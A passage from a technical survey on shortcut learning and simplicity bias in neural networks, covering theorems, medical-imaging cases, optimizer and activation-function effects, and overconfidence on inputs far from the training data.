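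*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues for a rival explanation, that networks quickly learn whichever features vary most in the raw data. In its experiments with red and green digits, color accounted for more of the variation between pictures than the digits' shapes did. Color is often both the easiest cue to compute and the largest source of variation, so most experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Experiments with very faint colors might, because they would reduce the variation due to color while leaving the rule about as simple.

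### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer relies on the simple feature in a special case, with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many features of pure noise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general result. Their main assumptions are as follows:

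- Among examples with the same label, the features vary independently of each other.
- One feature, x₁, separates the two classes with a single cut and a wide enough gap.
- No other feature can do this with a single cut, but at least one can do it with a more complicated boundary.
- The network has infinitely many hidden units, and it trains in infinitely small steps from starting weights that allow those units to change substantially.

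If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network's output depends on x₁ alone, however many other features there are. Let *P* be the projection that keeps x₁ and sets every other feature to zero, and let *P*⊥ be the projection that keeps everything else. For any two examples *x* and *x′*, the trained network *f* then satisfies

**f(Px + P⊥x′) = f(x)**

This is the scrambling test written as an equation. Taking every feature except x₁ from a different example makes no difference to the output.

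Like Kang and colleagues' theorem, the proof relies on the tendency of training to find the largest margin for a given size of weights. The margin here is the score in favor of the correct label on the training example where that score is lowest. Morwani and colleagues show that the network with the largest margin has just two kinds of hidden unit. One kind responds more strongly as x₁ rises and the other as x₁ falls, and neither responds to anything else. Because this margin measures the size of the output, not the distance from an example to the decision boundary, a network can maximize it and still be as easy to fool as the ones Shah and colleagues trained.

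Morwani and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in real pictures. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on 2,048 features from a large convolutional network, which had already been trained on ImageNet and whose weights they kept fixed. The small network was 93% accurate on a task with two classes of everyday objects. Its accuracy was still 90% when they kept a single direction in the feature space and took everything else from another picture. When they instead replaced only that direction, accuracy fell to 50%. A separate network could classify the pictures well using only the other directions, so the first network had left useful information unused.

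The experiment on real pictures shows that the network used little of the available information, but not that it relied on one crude visual cue. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on only one direction, and in real pictures that direction can combine shape, color, background and much else. In the theorem, the direction is a single feature, so the theorem supports a stronger conclusion. Morwani and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem.

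### Evidence from real images

In a published NeurIPS review of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a reviewer objected that anyone can construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased learner will fail, and asked for evidence that the paper's constructed datasets resemble real ones. The objection is fair, because real data seldom contain a perfect simple cue alongside dozens of perfect complex ones, and the experiments don't show how often something similar occurs.

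Medical imaging provides some cases that nobody set up deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was at that hospital.

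Newer models have a similar weakness. Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on many tissue images so that other developers can adapt them to particular diagnoses. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the features of nine of the ten such models studied could be used to predict which medical center an image came from with 93–99% accuracy. The study traced classification errors to similarities between images from the same center.

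*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) rightly warns that features can contain information about the hospital without a classifier using it. Its better evidence comes from PathoROB, a test of 20 pathology models on images from 34 centers. Several models grouped images more by center than by biology. When the researchers deliberately tied diagnoses to particular centers, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors. As recently as November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* still treated sensitivity to scanners and stains as a problem to be solved.

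In these cases the cue is an accident of how hospitals produce images. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a useful simple cue keeps a network from learning other useful things. The researchers photographed slices of prostate tissue in ten infrared bands, which reveal the tissue's chemistry, then stained the same slices with the usual dyes and photographed them in ordinary color. They trained identical convolutional networks from scratch on each kind of image to detect tumors, and tested them on different patients.

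Networks trained on the infrared images were 76.4% accurate, against 83.9% for those trained on the stained images, even though the infrared images should have had the advantage. To check whether the infrared images lacked the necessary information, Oh and colleagues trained another network to convert them into artificial stained images. A classifier trained on the artificial images was 83.2% accurate. Each artificial image was made from an infrared image alone, so the infrared images must have contained the information.

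In further tests, the researchers averaged away all spatial detail, leaving one overall spectrum for each image, and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy fell by less than half a point on infrared images but by more than 20 points on stained images. The infrared networks were in effect using the average chemistry of the tissue and almost none of its structure. As one would expect, they were much worse at finding small tumors.

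Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. Both kinds of network start with color, or its infrared equivalent, the spectrum, because it is directly in the pixels. In stained images, color alone fits the training labels poorly, so the network has to learn texture and shape. In infrared images, the spectrum alone fits about 83% of the training examples, and the network can fit some of the rest with small adjustments that don't carry over to new patients.

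The infrared networks' confidence was also less reliable, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the stained images. Oh and colleagues think this happens because unusual cases often differ from ordinary ones in structure, which barely affects the infrared networks' output. The networks can therefore produce much the same output for a case that a pathologist would find strange as for an ordinary one.

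This is good evidence that the pattern in Shah and colleagues' experiments can arise in real data, but the match is imperfect because the spectrum is a real sign of disease, not purely a shortcut. The data also came from only 14 patients, and pathologists had labeled the tissue from stained images, which may have favored the networks trained on those images. Oh and colleagues cite a study of similar infrared data in which spatial context did help. That study labeled individual pixels instead of whole image tiles, and Oh and colleagues suspect that the denser labels made it harder for a simple rule to fit the data.

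### Retests on newer models

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment with a four-layer fully connected network. Swapping the digits made nearly all its answers wrong, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. The result was the same with Muon, a newer optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features.

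Yunis also found that the two directions to which the network's first layer responded most strongly detected digits and had almost nothing in the vehicle half of the picture. He then retrained the network from scratch many times, each time preventing it from using the directions that earlier rounds had relied on most. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 70% of pictures, so the network now depended on them. But it also made more mistakes on ordinary test pictures, and the method failed in larger networks.

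Kang and colleagues also use a few dominant directions like these to explain why signals fade. The two views may therefore describe the same networks on different unfamiliar inputs, some that lack those directions and some that retain them.

A network that fails the scrambling test may still contain some trace of the complex feature. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) points out that even if a network's internal features describe both halves of the picture, a classifier trained on those features will rely more on the digits.

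Oh and colleagues tried three newer architectures on the infrared images. ConvNeXt, Swin v2 and MLP-Mixer reached between 77% and 79%, only slightly better than the original network. More than a dozen training methods meant to reduce shortcuts or overconfidence also had limited effect, with the best reaching about 80%. Many of these methods discourage reliance on color-like cues, which does some harm when the cue is partly a real sign of disease. Combining the infrared images with the artificial stained ones reached 84.7%.

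Models that handle both pictures and text can take shortcuts too. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such models did better than chance on questions about diagrams without seeing the diagrams. They must have been using something in the wording of the questions or answers.

Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard networks rely heavily on texture as a shortcut, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. This well-known claim may need revision. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent models it tested could still separate an object from its background when the original textures were replaced with random ones. This requires some sensitivity to shape, though separating an object from its background is a different task from naming it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled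 Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a network's reliance on a cue depends not only on its architecture but also on how reliable the cue was early in training.

The evidence for the slab results, the noisy simple feature and the exact order of cues still seems to come from the original studies, which used fairly small networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that transformers and language models also have a simplicity bias, but its experiments used simple networks. In those networks, the strength of the bias depended on design choices, particularly the nonlinear function in each layer. The paper concludes that the bias is very effective on average but not ideal for some real tasks.

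A stronger simplicity bias doesn't always make a network worse on unfamiliar inputs. Among the larger image models that *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) compared after fine-tuning, those with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution pictures, while those that computed more complex functions held up better against deliberate attacks. A simple rule causes errors only when its cue stops matching the label, and the cue may still work after many ordinary changes of style or image quality.

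## The view that the training data and setup decide which happens

A preference for simple rules does harm when the simplest rule is a shortcut, but it can help when the shortcut is more complicated than the reliable rule. Marty and colleagues argue that both can happen in the same task, depending on how much data the network trains on. With few examples, simplicity bias favors a crude shortcut over a reliable rule. With a great many examples, an elaborate rule that works only on the training distribution may perform even better there than the reliable rule, and the bias delays the network's switch to it.

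### What a rule costs in bits

The argument treats learning as compression and compares rules by their description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. If a rule gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the correction takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit if the rule gives each of two labels 50%, and about 0.015 bits if it gives the correct one 99%.

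Labels may be partly random, and every rule has to cover the cost of that randomness, so it makes no difference to the comparison. What remains is

**total cost = L + N × D**

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* is the average number of excess bits per example, compared with a rule that knows the true label probabilities. An ideal compressor uses the rule with the lowest total. This is Bayes' rule in bits again, now applied to rules that don't fit the data equally well.

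Since *L* counts once and *D* counts for every example, the best rule can change as *N* grows. Suppose the farmers' animal classifier could learn any of three rules. All the numbers here are invented.

- The background rule goes by whether there is grass. It takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.25 excess bits per example.
- The shape rule goes by the animal's outline. It takes 1,100 bits and costs 0.05 per example.
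- The farm rule combines the outline with clues to which farm took the picture, such as the fence, and with how common cows are on that farm. It takes 5,100 bits and has no excess cost.

| Training examples | Background rule | Shape rule | Farm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **350** | 1,150 | 5,100 |
| 20,000 | 5,100 | **2,100** | 5,100 |
| 200,000 | 50,100 | 11,100 | **5,100** |

The shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule but saves 0.2 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 examples. The farm rule takes another 4,000 bits and saves another 0.05 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total than the shape rule after 4,000 / 0.05 = 80,000 examples. Between 5,000 and 80,000 examples, the ideal compressor uses the shape rule, the only one of the three likely to work on a new farm.

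Below 5,000 examples, more data helps because every new picture adds to the penalty for relying on grass. More data hurts above 80,000 examples because the shape rule's small errors add up to a larger penalty than describing every farm. The model then gains accuracy by relying on the farms in its training data, but a new user's pictures won't come from those farms. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes make a model more robust.

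The limits of this window depend on the mix of examples and on pretraining. If the farmers added enough cows on snow that the background rule needed 0.55 extra bits per example, the shape rule would win after only 2,000 examples. Pretraining can leave a network with much of what it needs to recognize outlines. If that cut the description of the shape rule to 300 bits and left the other rules' descriptions unchanged, the window would run from 1,000 to 96,000 examples.

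The window would also vanish if the shape rule took more than 4,100 bits to describe. That rule would then never give the shortest total description, and the compressor would switch directly from the grass rule to the farm rule at 20,000 examples. If two rules fit the training data equally well, as in the star-and-moon example, their values of *D* are equal and adding more of the same data will never cause a switch.

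### The test with colored digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch rules when the formula predicts they will. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each image came from one of two environments, which are data sources that differ in how other features relate to the label. In one environment, high digits were red and low digits green, and in the other the colors were reversed. Some images also had a watermark, a strip of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge, with a pattern drawn from a set used only in that image's environment. A watermark alone doesn't help predict the label, but a network that has memorized the patterns can use them to identify the environment and therefore which label the color indicates.

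One setup tested color against shape, with no watermarks. Three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so color alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicted it. The other setup tested shape against watermarks. The environments were equally common, so color alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. The colors followed the flipped labels, so a network that used watermark and color together could be right every time if it memorized 50 patterns for each environment.

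To predict the switches, the researchers estimated *L* for each rule. They shuffled all the features but one, so that only that feature carried information, and trained new networks on larger and larger samples of the shuffled data. At each sample size, they measured how many more bits per label the network needed on new examples than a fully trained network did. The estimate of *L* is the sum of this excess over all the examples. If a network guessed blindly on the first 100 examples and was perfect from then on, the estimate would be 100 bits. Under this method, called prequential coding, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

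They then trained networks on the full images with different amounts of data. They scrambled one feature at a time, as Shah and colleagues did, and recorded the dataset size at which one feature overtook the other in importance. Across all configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.976. The networks switched away from color with less data when color was a noisier guide to the label, and they needed more data to switch to watermarks when there were more patterns to memorize. In the second setup, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell, as the account predicts.

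The researchers measured each feature alone and correctly predicted which one the network would rely on when the features were available together. To do this, they needed to know every candidate feature in advance and how well each predicted the label, and they had already trained the same kind of network on each one. A general idea that networks tend to learn simple rules would not have been enough to make the prediction.

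Marty and colleagues also mention several limitations. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate features and that the learner switches abruptly, but real networks shifted gradually and used a mixture near the crossover. Many real tasks have several partly predictive features that interact, so there may be no single dominant feature. Each estimate of *L* requires training many networks from scratch, so the experiments used only small fully connected networks and simple images.

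Longer training can also move a model away from the general solution when the model learns a task from examples in its input. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes how, for a given diversity of training tasks, a model that trains for long enough moves from a general method toward one based on tasks it has memorized.

### Changing the network's activation function

In the formula, *L* depends on the learner as well as the rule, so a different network should sometimes learn a different rule. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* tested this by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer. Most networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, or a similar function. The researchers instead had an algorithm choose the function's shape, which they represented as a line through about 50 adjustable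 points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's accuracy on validation data.

One test used pictures that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but with ten classes. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then searched for two new activation functions, one using validation data in which only the digit predicted the label, and the other using validation data in which only the photograph did. Each function steered new networks toward the intended half, even though both halves predicted the label in training. With enough training, however, the networks steered toward photographs came to rely mainly on the digits.

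The best activation function also varied with the task. For ordinary image classification, the search produced activation functions very close to those already in common use, with little gain in accuracy. The search helped much more when a network had to output a digit's value as a number or work with tabular data. The researchers measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls between two training examples. Low complexity worked better on some of the 16 tabular datasets, and high complexity on others. In one example they examined closely, randomly changing the weights of the most accurate network produced more complex functions than randomly changing the weights of less accurate ones. This suggests that the new activation functions had changed the prior itself, in roughly Mingard and colleagues' sense, by giving complex functions a larger share of the possible weight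 settings.

### Changing the optimizer

Changing the optimizer can change which function training finds, even though the network can compute the same set of functions. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that developers should choose optimizers partly for this effect, not just for speed. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which studies financial time series, argues that optimizers can select different functions even when their test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

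Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Adam, long the standard choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with small gradients can then move about as fast as one with large gradients, which gives less prominent features a better chance of being learned.

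Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent and Adam in a network with one hidden layer. One class formed one cluster of points and the other formed two, so the best boundary between them was bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary and uses only one of the two informative features, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent boundary that uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simpler loss than usual, but ordinary training gave similar boundaries. The benefit on new examples from the same distribution was small, about a third of a percentage point.

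The accuracy gap between Adam and SGD was larger when a shortcut failed. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had a small colored patch in the corner that indicated the digit's class. After the researchers swapped the patch colors, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.

Adam had only a small advantage over SGD on the joined digits and vehicles. In this version, the vehicle always predicted the label, and the digit did so 95% of the time. On each network's worst group of test pictures, typically one where the digit indicated the wrong label, accuracy was 14% with Adam and 1% with SGD, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 85% and 71%. So the Adam network had learned more about the vehicles than the SGD network had, but before retraining its answers still depended mostly on the digits.

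Muon goes further than Adam in making a network learn strong and weak features at similar speeds. The gradient for a layer is a matrix, which can be broken down into separate patterns of different strengths. Muon gives all these patterns the same strength before it updates the weights. It often trains large models faster than Adam, and several developers of language models now use it.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, found that the Muon optimizer can protect against shortcuts. They trained networks on colored digits whose color matched the label 99% of the time. On the rare mismatched digits, Muon did better than the simpler optimizers they compared it with, especially early in training. It also beat SGD on images that joined digits with vehicles, although Adam eventually caught up. On a language task where negation words are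 a misleading cue, Adam did slightly better than Muon.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) showed that the strength of a feature can change which optimizer does better. In their training images, the position of one lit pixel identified the digit. On images without that pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, but less accurate if it had been bright. SGD learns the strongest feature first, so it spends longer learning the digit's shape when the pixel is faint, while Muon starts learning the shape and the pixel at the same time.

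This experiment also bears on the disagreement about why networks prefer color to shape. Dimming the pixel makes it vary less but leaves the rule "look at which pixel is lit" just as short. SGD relied on the dimmed pixel less, which suggests that variation in the raw data matters in its own right. However, a network needs larger weights to respond to a faint pixel, so by some measures the rule becomes more complex.

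Dragutinović and colleagues also found tasks where Muon failed to learn a general rule. They trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The SGD model was almost as good at −2 as at 2, while the Muon model did badly. It had learned the steps more separately and hadn't combined them into a general method. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments are small and that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with SGD.

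Muon did better in larger experiments. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and language models of up to 354 million parameters. Muon gave the best average results on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images and on text with typing errors. These findings are compatible with the failures on small tasks. A corrupted picture usually keeps some of its useful features, so a network that has learned many of them has more left to use. A new combination of familiar elements requires one rule that covers them all, and an optimizer that learns everything in parallel may be less likely to find it. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it.

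One optimizer's advantage over another can depend on other details of training. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) built a task in which a rare kind of example made up 10% of the data. Training with Muon gave 67.6% accuracy on these examples, compared with 55.6% for SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. The researchers then froze the weights attached to irrelevant background inputs at their random starting values, so the network still received those inputs but could not adapt to them. Accuracy on the rare examples rose to 84.4% with Muon and 84.9% with SGD, eliminating Muon's advantage even though the rule and the examples had not changed.

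In a different task, the label was the product of ten hidden values, each +1 or −1, so knowing nine of them gave no information about the label. SGD scored 84.8% and Muon 75.0%. Therefore, there is no general ranking of optimizers by how well they avoid bad rules, and knowing only which optimizer a developer used is little help in predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs.

### What ordinary training examples leave out

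Data, activation functions and optimizers can all change which rule a network learns, but they don't determine which rule people want. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue that generalization outside the training distribution always needs information beyond ordinary training examples. As in the star-and-moon example, the bias of an architecture or optimizer can match what the designers meant only by coincidence.

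Teney and colleagues proposed learning several rules and choosing between them afterward. They trained a collection of models on the same data and penalized any two models for responding to the same features:

**loss = Σ (errors of each model) + λ × Σ (overlap between each pair of models)**

The penalty measures how much the models' input gradients overlap. A model's input gradient measures how much its top score changes when each part of its input changes slightly. If one model responds only to a digit and another only to a photograph, their gradients barely overlap and the penalty is close to zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

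They tested this on pictures made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every block predicted the label. In five batches of 32 ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights, every network relied on the handwritten digit alone. If random starts sample from a prior, as Mingard and colleagues suggest, that prior must strongly favor the digit here, and training more networks would be very unlikely to find the other rules.

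With the penalty, the collection included models that used each of the four blocks. In collections of 96, the best model for each block reached 96% on digits, 85% on house numbers, 72% on clothing and 62% on photographs. Networks trained on data in which only that block was informative reached 99.7%, 90%, 77% and 69%.

The gains on more realistic pictures were modest. One dataset shows people doing things in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and tests whether a model recognizes the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. It raised average accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2% on a test of whether classifiers carry over to a new visual style, such as sketches. These figures are best cases, because the researchers picked the best model by its score on the test data. The method also doesn't guarantee that any model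 in the collection will be robust. With too few models, one may mix reliable and unreliable features, and with too many, the reliable rule may be split among several.

Teney and colleagues claim only to have moved the need for extra information from training to the choice of model. The search for activation functions also needed this information, because its validation data specified which half of the picture counted. Even in Marty and colleagues' account, the window can be called a window for the robust rule only because someone has decided which rule is robust.

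The extra information can be as simple as a small set of pictures from the new conditions, or an expert's review of which parts of an image each model responds to.

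## Does the network's signal shrink or grow on unfamiliar inputs?

Kang and colleagues argue that a network reverts to a default answer because the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if an input moves away from the training data in almost any fixed direction, the network's scores eventually grow without limit and its confidence approaches 1. Both results can hold for the same network, though they seem opposed, because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input.

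### Why confidence rises as inputs grow

The theorem covers classifiers that use the ReLU activation function. As long as the same units stay switched on, such a network only multiplies and adds, so its scores are a linear function of the input. The function changes only where a unit switches on or off. These boundaries divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and the network computes one linear function in each. The proof then has three steps:

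1. Take any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward in a straight line from the origin, the input made up entirely of zeros. Each region is convex, so a line that has left a region can't enter it again. There are finitely many regions, so the line must end up in one that extends to infinity.
2. In that last region, the score of class *k* is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x leads every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α.
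3. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the formula below, so its confidence approaches 1 as the leads grow.

**confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead over each other class))**

The proof assumes that no two classes have the same vₖ in the last region, because the gap between their scores could not grow if they did. "Almost any" direction excludes directions where two classes tie exactly. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only delays the result because the gaps still grow.

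Hein and colleagues attribute the problem to the architecture. They prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond to how close an input is to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those examples.

Hein and colleagues tested how much scaling this takes in practice by multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger numbers until a network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and most of the scaled images exceeded it. But when they forced the scaled values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of the images.

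### Straight lines outside the training range

The theorem does not specify how far away the last region begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ReLU networks become almost linear just outside the training range. They trained fully connected networks to predict numbers and followed the predictions outward along lines from the origin. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

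They also proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in infinitely small steps. The gap between the prediction's slope and its final value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the origin. If a classifier's scores behave the same way, its confidence could start climbing soon after an input leaves the training range.

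Linear extrapolation determines which tasks such a network can get right far from its data. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a network trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve's slope is about 6 at the upper edge, so beyond it the network predicts roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6 and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100. Xu and colleagues found similar failures with cosines and square roots. Their networks could extrapolate a sum of absolute values, which is linear along every line from the origin, but only with suitable training settings.

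Networks extrapolated linear targets well when the training data covered enough directions. If the true rule is y = 2x but every training example has a positive *x*, a function that equals 2x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones fits the data just as well, and a ReLU network can compute either. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network learns the correct linear rule, given enough data, if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs were always negative.

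They suggest this is one reason shortcuts do harm. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data have no direction that separates the animal from the background, which is a geometric description of underspecification.

Networks don't always extrapolate linearly. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that an infinitely wide network extrapolates quadratically near the origin when all its training inputs lie very far from it. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' theorem, which describes what happens as inputs move away from the origin.

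### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues fix a direction and let the input grow without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly studied images and text, and their theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1. In their account, an input becomes unfamiliar by leaving the directions the weights respond to, not by growing larger.

In a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the signal can shrink on some unfamiliar inputs and grow on others. Suppose the training examples lay near (1, 0) for the first class and (−1, 0) for the second, and the classifier learned to score the first class higher than the second by 2x₁. Its confidence in the first class is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁)).

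| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0.998 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.03, 3) | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| (3, 300) | 6 | 0.998 |

Only (1, 0) resembles the training data. The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the origin, but the network assigns one class a probability near 100% for (3, 0) and 50% for (0, 3). If the two classes were equally common in training, 50% is also the OCS.

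The last two rows lie in the same direction, and (3, 300) is a hundred times as far out as (0.03, 3). Hein and colleagues' theorem holds in this direction because even a tiny x₁ eventually becomes large as inputs move farther out. But if real inputs never exceed 10 on either scale, no input in this direction would get a confidence above 0.55, and in practice the network would look as if it reverts to a default.

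So whether the signal shrinks or grows depends on how much of the feature that the network uses is present in the input, not on how far the input is from the training data. The input (1, 3) has a value of x₂ that never occurred in training, but it has the usual amount of x₁, so the network is exactly as confident as before. It ignores x₂, just as the networks that relied on a digit ignored the vehicle beside it.

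Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on several kinds of unfamiliar image. Their digit classifier averaged 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.49 on gray versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. This order is consistent with confidence depending on how many familiar features remain, since letters consist of the same sort of pen strokes as digits. All four averages are well above 0.10, the value for full reversion with ten equally common classes.

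The explanation fits the network trained on CIFAR-10 less well. Its confidence was 0.95 on new pictures like those it was trained on and between 0.74 and 0.80 on other sets of photographs, but 0.83 on blurred random noise. The noise contains nothing familiar to a person, but it presumably activated some of the features the network had learned, much as impulse noise did in the age estimator. Finding out which features an input contains requires looking inside the network, because a person's impression of the picture can be misleading.

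Hein and colleagues also searched near the noise images for versions that made the network as confident as possible. Average confidence reached 1.00 in all four networks they tested, although the altered images still looked like noise. The low average confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images therefore holds only when nobody has chosen the images to fool the network.

They then trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise, including these worst cases. In the CIFAR-10 network, confidence on plain noise fell to 0.10, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its confidence on pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of objects, stayed at 0.76. The median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so extreme confidence became harder to reach but was still possible.

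### Adding a class for "none of these"

A more direct remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others, and to train it on unrelated images. This alone may not help far from the training data, because the extra class has a linear score like the others, and another class's score may grow faster.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed how the network calculates the extra score. If *g* stands for the features that reach the last layer, an ordinary class has the score w · g + b. The "none" class has the score

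**w · g² + b, with every weight in w positive**

where g² means that each feature is squared. When the features become ten times as large, the part of an ordinary score that depends on them also becomes ten times as large, but for the "none" class it becomes a hundred times as large. Rashid and colleagues proved that the "none" class eventually wins in almost every direction in a ReLU network, under much the same condition as in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

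One test used random noise moved very far from the training data, either by multiplying it by 10,000 or by shifting it a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. Each method's threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary test images as familiar. At that threshold, standard networks accepted more than 99% of the distant inputs. Networks with the squared score accepted none on any of the five datasets. Networks with an ordinary "none" class accepted anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the dataset and the direction.

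On realistic unfamiliar images, the squared score made little difference. When trained on CIFAR-10, the standard network wrongly accepted 51% of such images on average, compared with 5.7% for the network with an ordinary "none" class and 6.0% for the network with the squared score. Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from training on extra images. The squared score would add little if realistic images mostly weaken the features, because the square of a small number is even smaller. When the features are weak, the "none" class can get the highest score only through its constant *b* and whatever the network learned from the extra images.

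### Layer normalization

Layer normalization prevents runaway growth in a different way. For each input, it takes the list of features at some point in the network, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.2, 0, 1.2), so the tenfold difference in size doesn't reach later layers.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. They proved that without layer normalization, some training sets make the average prediction, taken over random starting weights, grow without limit as inputs move farther from the training data. With a single layer normalization step anywhere in the network, the average prediction stays within a finite limit on all inputs, whatever the training set. The limit they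 derive increases with the number of training examples, so it may be far above the network's actual predictions.

The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that, with some weight settings, a network with layer normalization can fit the training data as well as possible and still allow arbitrarily large outputs. Gradient descent from ordinary random starting weights doesn't end at those settings in the cases their theorem covers.

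In small experiments with ordinary finite networks, those without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon leveled off. Other networks learned to predict a structural property of proteins from examples below a certain surface area, and were then tested on larger proteins. On these, networks with layer normalization had an R² of 0.50 and those without it had 0.31, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Their scores on small proteins were almost equal. Layer normalization also helped networks estimate the ages of people from ethnic groups absent from the training data.

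Ziomek and colleagues stress that bounded predictions aren't necessarily correct. If the true relationship keeps rising, the error of a network that levels off will keep growing. Bounded scores can also still give high confidence. Rashid and colleagues point out that batch normalization, a similar method, keeps scores bounded on the training data but can still allow very large scores on a distant test input.

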